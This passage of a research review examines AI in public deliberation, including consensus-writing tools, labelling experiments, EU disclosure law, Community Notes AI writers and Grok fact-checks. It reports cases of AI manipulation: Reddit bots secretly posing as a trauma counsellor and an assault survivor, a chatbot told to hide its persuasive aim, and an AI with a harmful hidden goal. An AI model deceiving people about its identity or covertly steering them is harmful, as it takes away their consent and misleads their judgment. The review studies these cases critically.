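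The designers reply that a statement can record disagreement. It could say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. They also intend it as material for further discussion, not as a binding decision. People may also endorse a statement because they think the process was fair. But the procedure supports the critic, because a vote among 16 drafts always has a winner, even if everyone dislikes all of them. Members' endorsement ratings would reveal this if somebody checked them. A simpler safeguard would be to put "none of these" on the ballot.

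A second objection is that members never argue with each other. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call the result "deliberation without citizens". They argue that members change their minds because an algorithm has calculated what they will accept, not because another person has answered their reasons. They also object to a large technology company supplying the tools of democracy, and want more attention to parties, unions and social movements.

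According to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler conceded at a public event that the method is "minimally deliberative" and suggested combining it with ordinary discussion. Members encounter other people's reasons through what the AI writes, but they can't ask each other what they meant or point out mistakes directly. The theory that groups reason well because listeners test speakers' arguments depends on that kind of exchange. A member who knows that a popular claim is false can say so only in a critique, which the AI may not use.

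In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra adds that the experiments did not measure whether members came to respect or trust each other. The designers accept that private mediation loses much of this respect and trust, but answer that it also frees people from social pressure and that nobody yet knows whether a good proposal requires trust and empathy.

Sætra also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they think an AI is neutral. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raise a similar concern in a letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*. They argue that people may trust the system because they misunderstand how its designers built it, including how it ranks statements. The 2026 assessment focuses more on the risk that people will distrust an algorithm. It proposes explaining clearly how the system works,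 which could help with both problems.

Independent experiments would make these disputes easier to settle. In 2025, Palomo Hernández noted that only the design team had tested the Habermas Machine, and the later analysis of ambiguity reused the team's data.

### Polis and statements that both sides accept

Polis looks for common ground without writing anything. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's, and the software groups people who vote alike. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that Polis then looks for statements likely to win approval in every group. Unlike the Habermas Machine, which predicts people's votes from what they write, Polis starts from votes they have cast.

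Suppose 100 people vote, and Polis finds one group of 80 and another of 20.

| Statement | Approval in the group of 80 | Approval in the group of 20 | Overall approval | Product of the two groups' approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cars from the centre | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| Close two streets on Saturdays | 65% | 70% | 66% | 0.46 |

The ban would win a simple vote. Polis instead multiplies the two groups' approval rates, which favours the Saturday closures because a statement needs support from both groups to score well.

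Broad approval can be evidence of truth as well as of compromise. Suppose a factual statement is as likely to be true as false, and each of two groups approves 70% of true statements and 40% of false ones. Approval from one group raises the chance that the statement is true to 64%. If the groups make their mistakes independently, approval from both raises it to 75%. Community Notes, which adds context to posts on X, relies on a similar idea. But if both groups make the same mistakes, the second group's approval adds no evidence, and a false statement that appeals to both will look like common ground.

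Dong and colleagues also examined four Polis conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Ambiguous statements were no better than clear ones at winning support from both groups. Dong and colleagues suggest that people on both sides may want to know what a proposal would mean in practice before they support it.

The designers of the Habermas Machine argue that Polis can miss the reasoning behind people's positions, because votes don't record it. Someone who approves of the Saturday closures to help cafés votes the same way as someone who wants to cut pollution or someone who misunderstood the proposal. But Polis's results are easier to check, because the statements are people's own words and anyone can recount the votes.

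### A set of statements for everyone

When a forum has several camps, a single statement may leave some out. Generative social choice combines language models with voting theory to produce a set of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers. If 100 people get five statements, every 20 who share a view should have one. Suppose 60 people want a car ban for cleaner air, 20 oppose it because they fear it will hurt shops, and 20 worry about disabled access. The first camp would get three statements and the others one each.

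*Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes PROSE, a working version that uses GPT-4o. It generates many possible statements from what people have written and predicts how strongly each person would support each one. It then looks for a statement with as many strong supporters as possible, and repeats the search until the set of statements is complete. How proportional the set is depends on how accurately the model predicts people's support.

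The five statements could help people reason because they preserve conflicting reasons. A reader can compare the worry about disabled access with the case for cleaner air, whereas a single statement might reduce both to a promise to "balance everyone's needs". However, readers can't tell from the statements alone which reasons are sound. If 40 of the 100 people believed a false claim about pollution, two of the five statements could repeat it. A forum would still have to check the claims, and somebody would have to make the decision.

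### Whether summaries keep minority views

Many forums would use an AI for the simpler job of summarising what people have said. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested how well summaries by 18 models represented people with minority views. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on American tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked each writer whether their view differed from most people's. They then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

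The scores were lower for people who said they were in the minority, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Opinions that software identified as unusual also scored lower, by 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen sets of opinions differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the gaps don't simply come from comparing a small group with a large one.

The gaps are modest but not trivial, given that the models' overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62. Their exact sizes are uncertain because the scores came from a specially trained model whose ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48).

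Of all the opinions in the two minority sets, fewer than one in ten appeared in both. Some people who felt alone held common opinions, while others made unusual points without realising it. One person argued that tariffs were good for public discussion because they restarted conversations about race. A forum that asked only self-described minorities to check its summary would probably miss points like that.

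Giving rare opinions less space can be fair, since a short summary of 1,000 opinions should say more about the common ones. But the number of people who make a point is a poor guide to its importance. In the clinic example, only Ana knew about the flood zone, and a summary that dropped her comment as an outlier could have led the group to choose the wrong site.

The Habermas Machine's critique round is a partial remedy because people can object before the text is final. A forum could post a draft summary, ask every member which of their points is missing, and list those points underneath in the members' own words. A fact that few members raised would then stay visible even if the AI didn't recognise its importance.

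## Surveys and experiments on labelling the AI

Knowing that an AI wrote an argument or summary may change how people respond to it. A label could make them harder to persuade, less willing to join the discussion or less trusting of the AI. These effects can occur separately. For example, someone might distrust an AI but still find its argument convincing, or trust it but prefer to talk with people.

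### A label that only says "AI"

In most experiments, telling people they are dealing with an AI hardly changes how much it persuades them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue against beliefs held by 955 people. Just over half had named a conspiracy theory, and the rest some other claim that experts reject. The researchers told some people that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels. Instructing the model to sound more human made no difference either.

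"Expert" is an ambiguous label, though. In comments at the end, 45% of the people in that group described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Labels on written messages had just as little effect. In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message supporting a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026). Some readers were told that an "expert AI model" had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Support rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI-label and no-label groups differed by only 0.1 points, give or take about two points. But the word "expert" may have offset a loss of persuasiveness that a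 plain AI label would have caused.

In the British chatbot experiment, the plain label may have failed because it gave people no new information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. Forum members are more likely to mistake a bot called "Alex" for a person. The written messages are closer to a forum in this way, because 39% of readers who saw no label thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an AI had. The label therefore gave many readers new information, but it still had no clear effect.

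COVID-19 may be an exception. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 British and American adults with negative views of the vaccine. Claude Sonnet 4 argued with each person against a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by 13 when they thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, although the researchers had predicted a larger drop with the AI label.

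Part of that gap may exist because they excluded 87 people who doubted that their "human" partner was human, a check that nobody in the AI group could fail. If those 87 had not changed their minds at all, the average fall under the human label would have been about 9 points, still more than the 7 under the AI label. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI when their health is at stake, and that they have grown warier of it in general. Either could explain why their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues.

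ArgumentBot's label comparison was too imprecise to show how labelling affects persuasion in group chats. Current evidence suggests that labelling a forum's AI does little to reduce its persuasiveness, except perhaps on sensitive subjects. The label also does not protect readers from an AI that is wrong.

### Openness to the other side

An AI label can make people more willing to listen. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,116 people. Everyone in each experiment saw the same message opposing their own view, and only its supposed source varied. People rated ChatGPT as less biased and better informed than either another participant or an expert on the subject. They were more receptive to a message about vaccination when they thought it came from Google's Bard rather than a social media influencer. They also felt about 4.5 points warmer towards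 people on the other side of the gun control debate when the message seemed to come from an AI rather than an advocacy group.

Influencers and advocacy groups are easy sources for an AI to outperform. The experiment with an expert tested what people thought of the source, but the reported results don't include how receptive they were. People who say they are open to a message may not change their minds, and Lu and colleagues call their evidence of attitude change preliminary.

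Those readers thought the AI was less biased than a human expert, whereas the people who argued about COVID-19 found it less neutral than a supposed student or journalist. Reading one message may feel very different from having an AI dispute one's beliefs for three rounds. People may also decide that a source is neutral because it has convinced them. Similarly, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people moved further towards the views of opponents they believed were AIs, but they guessed who their opponent was after the debate, so the change of mind may have caused the belief.

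Greater openness helps only if the message deserves it. Tormala told Stanford's business school that the research was "agnostic to whether or not the information is accurate", as Walsh (2025) reports in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*

### A label that names a bias or a purpose

People react much more strongly to a label that indicates which way the AI may lean. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 talk to 2,144 Americans between December 2025 and January 2026. Each person held a belief that conflicts with the consensus among economists, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed the AI to argue for the consensus without deception. Before the chat, people saw one of three warnings or none.

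| Warning | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| AI systems may be biased | About 1.17 |
| This AI's training data leans against your party's views | 0.93 |
| A similar warning, plus facts linking OpenAI's chief executive to the other party | 0.86 |

The strongest warning cut persuasion by 28%. The general warning, to treat AI as a helpful tool instead of a final authority, had no detectable effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's fuller results. It probably resembles the disclaimers that many people already expect under a chatbot.

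The AI was defending the expert view, so if the economists are right, the strongest warning left people with less accurate beliefs. Among those who had strongly held the mistaken belief, 34% abandoned it without a warning, compared with 22% after the strongest one. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more, which in another setting might be a sign of careful thought.

The researchers also gave the two parties opposite warnings about the same model, telling Democrats that its training data leaned right and Republicans that it leaned left. Both groups became harder to persuade, with no significant difference between them. The information about the chief executive's politics was factual, but the researchers selected it to suit each party. A warning can therefore make people harder to persuade whether or not it describes the AI fairly. A forum that wants to warn members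 about bias should first measure how its AI answers political questions, then show everyone the same results.

Disclosing the AI's purpose had a larger effect than disclosing a bias. In the British experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions moved 6.3 points towards its position, about half as far as the others. But those instructions told the chatbot to hide its goal of persuading them, which would make almost anyone suspicious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test that order separately, so it is unclear how much of the effect it caused. An honest forum AI would have no such order, so publishing its instructions might reduce persuasion by less.

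A label can also appear beside each message during a conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested this with 488 people who asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. Their tool tagged manipulative messages, highlighted the wording and explained what the AI might gain. People who saw these disclosures moved 78% less towards the AI's aim than people who didn't. In earlier interviews with 12 people, short tags under messages held their attention, but hardly anyone used a detailed side panel. A forum could likewise put a few words beside the AI's name, with a link to the rest.

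### When lower trust is an improvement

In the British experiment, the plain label had little effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulated they felt. The fuller disclosure made them rate it 5 points colder on a 100-point scale and more manipulative. They also found the methods of the campaign behind it less acceptable and supported heavier penalties. Disclosure therefore gives operators a reason to avoid instructions they would be embarrassed to publish.

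The warnings of political bias also slightly lowered people's trust in AI chatbots generally, by 0.10 standard deviations for the strongest warning, and their willingness to have an AI challenge their opinions again, by 0.20.

Whether such a fall is good depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose members accept 80% of an AI's answers to yes-or-no questions and guess on the rest, and a label cuts the share they accept to 40%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the label lowers members' accuracy from 82% to 66%. If it is right only 30% of the time, the label raises their accuracy from 34% to 42%. A useful label would make members reject wrong answers more often than right ones.

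No experiment here shows that a label helps people judge when to trust an AI. Smith and colleagues used a manipulative AI, and people who saw the tags rightly judged it less reliable and less ethical. But DiGiuseppe and Robison used an AI told to be truthful, and people trusted it less too. A better test would randomly assign each kind of label to AIs arguing for right and wrong answers, then measure how accurate people's answers were.

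### Who would join

People can't learn anything from an AI facilitator if its presence keeps them away. For *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany in February 2025, using quotas to make the sample resemble the population. Each person read descriptions of six out of 12 jobs in an online discussion, such as checking facts, summarising contributions or choosing participants. The researchers randomly chose three of the six to describe as the work of AI tools and described the other three as the work of humans, usually moderators. After each description, people said how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the discussion to be.

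| Share of answers above the middle of the scale | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in taking part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expected a good discussion | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Based on these figures, a forum that replaced human moderators with AI would lose about one in six interested members. When the 761 people who had at least once shown no interest in a discussion run with AI were asked why, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

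Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new "deliberative divide" between people who are comfortable with AI and people who are not. AI lowered people's interest by an average of 0.30 points on a seven-point scale. With other attitudes held constant, their model implies a drop of about 0.56 points for someone who rates AI's risks two points higher than average, and almost no drop for someone two points below average. People who saw more benefits in AI, used it more or thought it could develop human qualities also minded it less. Views on technology in general made no difference.

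A forum with an AI could therefore have too few of the members most likely to question it. If the topic is AI in schools, for example, the AI's presence might change the result before anyone posts.

The survey asked about interest in an imaginary event, and each person saw both AI and human versions, which may have sharpened the contrast. Evidence from people's behaviour is mixed. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, more people dropped out under the "expert" label (47.5%) than under the AI label (42.7%), for unknown reasons.

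### Why people may like an AI they did not want

Participants in the charity experiment preferred having an AI facilitator, and the Habermas Machine's statements were rated higher than those of human mediators. These results are compatible with the German survey, partly because the people who rated the AI had already agreed to take part, usually for money. Suppose that of 100 people invited to a discussion, 47 would join with a human moderator but only 40 with an AI. If 30 of the 40 enjoy it, the organisers can truthfully report 75% approval, but that figure excludes the 60 people who stayed away.

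The comparisons also differed, since the Germans compared an AI with a human, while the donors compared an AI facilitator with no facilitator. Someone could reasonably prefer a human moderator to an AI, and an AI to no moderator. Experience may also change people's minds, because some fear a clumsy or domineering AI and then meet a helpful one.

Organisers could separate these explanations by sending real invitations, half mentioning an AI moderator and half a human one. They would record who turned up and ask everyone the same questions before and after the forum. Offering a human moderator to those who want one might keep some sceptics in, but it would also group people by their attitude to AI.

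### Reasons to disclose that do not depend on the effects

Labelling an AI matters for consent, even if the label neither reduces persuasion nor makes people more accurate. People may be willing to tell other residents about their health or money but not an AI, and they can't make that choice without knowing who is reading. Ballot and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, told them the truth afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Forum members usually haven't agreed to take part in such studies, as the undisclosed experiment on Reddit showed.

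Accountability is another reason to label the AI. If an AI posts a false claim about a local shop, the owner needs to know whom to ask for a correction. The AI cannot answer for what it wrote, so the label should name the person or organisation that runs it.

Members also need to know whether a speaker holds the view it states. When a resident writes "I'd stop driving into town if you charged me", the others learn what one driver would do, but they learn nothing about anyone's plans if an AI writes it. Similarly, if ten residents argue for a car ban, it has at least ten supporters, but ten AI messages in its favour may not represent any. Readers who know that a message came from an AI can still judge its argument on its merits without mistaking it for testimony or a vote.

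These reasons support disclosing more than the fact that a participant is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that covert influence is objectionable because it hides its purpose, and a source label doesn't reveal that purpose. The case for honesty is also strongest when deception would be most effective. If labelling a chatbot as human really does make it nearly twice as effective against COVID-19 conspiracy theories, a health agency will be tempted to mislabel its chatbot, which would correct some false beliefs by giving people a new one about who they were talking to.

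### Whether an AI can be a partner in deliberation

Labelling an AI does not address some critics' doubt that it belongs in deliberation at all. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that deliberation is supposed to give people a voice and recognition as well as produce decisions. They cite Alnemr (2020) and Lazar and Manuali (2024) for the concern that an AI standing between participants could weaken that voice and recognition.

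Taken further, this becomes an argument that an AI cannot be a partner in deliberation, because a partner can change their mind in response to what you say, has to live with the result, and owes you an explanation for rejecting your view. An AI instructed to defend a parking charge will never have to pay it, and will keep defending it however well a resident answers.

One reply is that people already deliberate with the help of maps, minutes and briefing papers, none of which are partners. An AI with no standing in the group can still point out that a site floods, and members can check the claim. The results from Boissin and colleagues fit this reply, since the same arguments changed beliefs about equally under either label.

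This reply works for an AI that supplies facts or objections. It does not justify giving an AI a vote, counting its agreement towards a consensus or letting it answer a resident on the council's behalf. It is also weaker when the AI writes a large share of the messages, because members who spend their time answering an AI get less recognition from each other, even if they all know it is an AI.

### What the law requires

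Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026 as scheduled, although penalties for high-risk AI systems are on hold (Fadilpašić, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, 2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are dated 20 July, 13 days earlier.

Providers, broadly the companies that develop AI systems, must tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. It may well be obvious with a chatbot on its own website, since many people in the British experiment recognised one without a label, but it probably would not be with a bot that has a human first name in a busy thread. A forum that builds its own bot on another company's model may count as the bot's provider, so it should not assume that the duty belongs to somebody else.

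The European Commission says that deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, have a separate duty to clearly label AI-generated text published on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it or taken editorial control. This could cover an automatic summary of a public debate. If a moderator checks the summary and takes responsibility for it, the rule may not require a label, although members would still have good reason to want one.

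Providers must also add machine-readable marks, which readers may not see, to AI-generated content. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives 2 December 2026 as the start of the marking duties. The European Commission gives the August date for Article 50 as a whole, so the December date may be a later deadline for some of the marking rules. A forum should check which date applies to its system, but neither date affects the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI.

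EU rules on political advertising go further than Article 50 by requiring advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, explain how. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend those rules as a model for persuasive AI, but the rules do not currently cover chatbots. A forum in the EU can therefore satisfy Article 50's duty to inform with the kind of label that had almost no effect on persuasion. Publishing its AI's purpose and instructions would be voluntary.

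## Observation of live forums and public assemblies

Nobody pays people on a live forum to read an AI's messages, and they can ignore the AI, argue with it or complain about it. This makes the evidence more realistic than evidence from a ten-minute experiment, but harder to interpret, because researchers seldom control who sees the AI.

### Undisclosed bots on Change My View

Members of Change My View, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone whose comment changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than a thousand AI-generated comments there. They used 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes bots that claimed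 to be a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that the researchers screened the comments for harmful content before posting them but let the invented identities through.

In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The comparison is loose because people choose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in.

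A count of deltas also doesn't measure accuracy. The forum exists to challenge posters' views, so a bot that follows its rules argues for a falsehood whenever the poster is right. Suppose 100 people post factual claims, 60 of them correct, and a bot changes one mind in five regardless of who is right. It receives 20 deltas, but 12 people switch from a correct belief to a wrong one and only 8 do the reverse, so the number with correct beliefs falls from 60 to 56.

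The false identities made matters worse, because readers could mistake an AI's inventions for a trauma counsellor's testimony.

The forum's moderators told members about the experiment in late April 2025. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, and the moderators called the project "psychological manipulation", according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer condemned the project on moral and legal grounds. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the topic's importance justified it, as eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports. The university stood by its approval of the study, but the principal investigator received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*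 (2025).

Members did not know about the bots, so the episode can't show how they would have treated a labelled AI. Earlier experiments suggest that a plain label would have made little difference to persuasion. But it would have let members choose whether to engage with the bots, and an honest bot could not have claimed to be a survivor.

### How Community Notes scores a note

The social network X uses AI more openly. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes, with sources, on posts they think are misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

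To find such notes, a program fits this model to the ratings:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program infers the viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past, and they largely match left and right in politics, according to Li and Bakker (2026) in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. The last term accounts for support that comes only from like-minded raters, and the remaining support counts as helpfulness.

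Suppose the overall average is 0.5 and ten people of average leniency rate two notes. Nine lean left, with a viewpoint of −1, and one leans right, with a viewpoint of +1.

| Note | Average rating on the left | Rating on the right | Average of all ten | Helpfulness in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The minister is lying again" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| "This photo is from 2019" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

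The note about the minister has the higher average rating. But if its viewpoint is −0.5, the model predicts ratings of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from the left and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from the right. Viewpoint then explains its ratings completely, so its helpfulness is zero. Viewpoint can't explain why both sides liked the note about the photo.

The real program also pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome the pull. If the pull were equal to five extra ratings of zero helpfulness, the note about the photo would score 0.15 after five ratings and 0.27 after 45. This stops a few enthusiasts from getting a note shown, but it also penalises late notes.

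As with Polis, approval from opposed groups is some evidence that a note is true, unless both groups make the same mistake.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI writers that propose notes. People still rate the notes, and AI-written ones are labeled on the rating form. The label also appears on the note's detail page, which someone who only glances at the note under a post may never open.

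The AI writers' share has grown quickly. An early Tow Center analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible to the public each day. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that by June 2026 a single AI writer was producing 52% of the notes X showed. They work on Community Notes for X's owner and built the writer themselves.

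Whether AI notes do better than human ones depends on which notes a researcher compares. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones from September 2025 to March 2026. But the AI writers chose from posts that users had already flagged, while people can write about any post, including ones few raters will see.

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months, using Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to write notes. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. This closer comparison reversed the earlier result, with X showing 13.1% of the AI's notes and 18.0% of the human ones.

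Timing explains at least part of that reversal. The AI had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and got a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes then had a real but modest advantage in helpfulness, scoring 0.21 compared with 0.18 for human notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54% of the rest.

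The two studies agree more closely about notes that received a final verdict. R Street Institute found that 89% of AI notes with a verdict were judged helpful, compared with 69% of human ones. Li and Bakker's figures imply 92% and 81% on the same posts. But R Street Institute's figures also show that about 80% of AI notes and 87% of human notes were still waiting for enough ratings to receive a verdict.

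### Helpful notes and accurate notes

Helpfulness ratings reflect readers' judgments, and none of these comparisons checked whether the notes were accurate. Li and Bakker found that raters credited the AI's notes with good sources more often than the human ones (58% against 51%) and complained less about bias. Among raters with criticisms, however, about as many marked the AI's notes incorrect (24%) as marked the human ones (23%). The AI's advantage seems to lie in sourcing and tone, with no sign that raters noticed fewer errors in its notes.

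Raters were also more likely to say that the AI's notes weren't needed (37% against 26%), often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. An AI in a forum could likewise waste people's attention by correcting things nobody believed.

There is some direct evidence that the system produces accurate notes. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it was published before AI writers joined. A similar check of AI notes would be more useful than another comparison of ratings.

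Such a check matters because X lets AI writers submit more notes when raters approve of their work. A writer's score is the share of its notes judged helpful minus the share judged unhelpful. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and a score of 20% allows 500. This gives developers a strong reason to avoid claims that divide raters, even when the evidence is clear.

The AI writer that Miller and colleagues built also learned from past ratings what people find helpful. It tracks the ratings on each new note and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time. The writer produced 52% of the notes shown using only 22% of all ratings. But early deletion could also remove a correct note that its first few readers disliked. The mathematics experiment showed that training on approval is risky, although requiring approval from both sides makes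 raters harder to exploit.

Of the posts on which X showed a note, 42% had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI's note and found no reason to write another. It could also mean that some people have stopped looking for posts that need notes. Nobody can tell how many of the AI's notes a person would have written without comparing similar posts on which the AI was not allowed to write notes.

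A newer feature keeps people more involved. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes notes that an AI drafts when an experienced volunteer flags a post. Other volunteers rate the draft and suggest changes, and the AI can revise it. This resembles the critique round of the Habermas Machine, except that the volunteers judge a factual correction. X fairly readily replaces drafts that raters dislike, but it sets a very high bar for changing a note they have found helpful, unless the note turns out to be inaccurate.

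Even with AI writers, most false posts still get no note. NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, found that 93.1% of the false claims it examined on X about the November 2026 American elections had no visible note, according to EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026).

### Asking Grok in a thread

Users of X can also bring a labelled AI into a conversation themselves by tagging Grok, X's chatbot, which replies publicly under its own name. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025. In about 37% of the requests, users asked for information, and in 18% they asked Grok to verify something. Most users (77%) tagged Grok only once, and its replies rarely reached anyone besides the person who had asked, so it was closer to a private adviser than its public setting suggests.

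Grok's clearest advantage over Community Notes is speed. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests made to Grok in January and February 2026 to check posts. The median response time was 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the posts they analysed ever showed a Community Note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok.

Among posts that Grok judged either true or false, it called 51.4% true. Another AI, Perplexity, agreed with about four in five of Grok's verdicts in a sample, so many of the people asking had probably doubted something accurate. They can't get confirmation from Community Notes, because X never shows a note that confirms a post, although volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on these posts. A forum AI that only debunked false claims would also leave accurate ones unconfirmed, and it might make people more suspicious of everything, as may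 have happened to the students who discussed news stories in groups of three.

Grok's answers gave people little evidence to reason with. Only 30% named a source or included a link, 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Alex Mahadevan, who teaches media literacy at the Poynter Institute, advises people to leave a post and look for reliable sources elsewhere, but he told Al Jazeera that he sees the opposite happening with Grok (*As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*).

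*@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, compared Grok's verdicts on 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while they agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. A later version, which Wack and Warren summarise, used 188 posts and put the figures at 57.9% and 59.3%. The gap narrowed partly because Grok's agreement with the fact-checkers rose, but more because they agreed less with each other. Since professionals disagree this often, agreement with them is a rough measure of accuracy, and a score of 58% doesn't mean that Grok was wrong the other 42% of the time.

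People who rely on Grok also adopt its mistakes, but asking a second AI would expose some of them. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts both had rated. On 13.6% of those posts, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. A forum could flag such conflicts for a person to check.

Grok seems particularly weak on breaking news and manipulated images. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes its difficulties during the fighting of June 2025, when fake and recycled footage was circulating. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found a more mixed record in the 2026 Middle East conflict, when Grok sometimes missed manipulated material but at other times answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers. Grok may be most dependable when people have already checked the claim.

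Accurate answers help only if people accept them. Renault and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans and found that AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. On X, Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for a check, while Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. Naming the model can therefore divide a forum if its members already associate that model with one side.

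The experiment took place in a survey, so it doesn't show what happens when people encounter Grok in a heated thread. Wack and Warren could see users' questions but not whether the users believed the answers.

Grok may also have drawn people away from checking claims together. Indicator's *Grok is this true?* describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who used three months of data to project how active Community Notes would have been if Grok had never joined X. In the three months after Grok joined, volunteers wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. Participation could have fallen for other reasons, but if Grok caused the drop, some users left a process that requires agreement between people with opposing views and relied on one chatbot's opinion instead.

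### An automated moderator in a deliberative poll

Public assemblies give researchers more control because organisers choose the participants and can survey them before and after. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) reports on a September 2021 deliberative poll about climate and energy, in which 962 Americans met by video in 104 groups. An automated moderator ran every group, and participants could see that no human was in charge.

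The moderator kept a queue of speakers, gave each 45 seconds, prompted people who had said little and stepped in when someone was uncivil. It had members vote on whether they had covered the arguments for and against a proposal, rather than deciding itself when they had discussed it enough. The moderator predates ChatGPT, and its job was much narrower than that of facilitators such as the GPT-5 model in the hiring experiment.

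People's opinions changed on 66 of 72 questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. Opinions changed significantly on 22 of the 27 questions that had sharply divided the parties, compared with a control group of 661 people who only answered the surveys. Republicans' opinions changed most, although many still opposed a firm deadline for phasing out oil and gas. Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power.

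The closest thing to a measure of accuracy was agreement with four statements about climate change, such as that it is a serious problem. Agreement rose among participants, especially those who were most sceptical at the start. The rise probably reflects some learning, but how serious a problem is depends partly on what people value.

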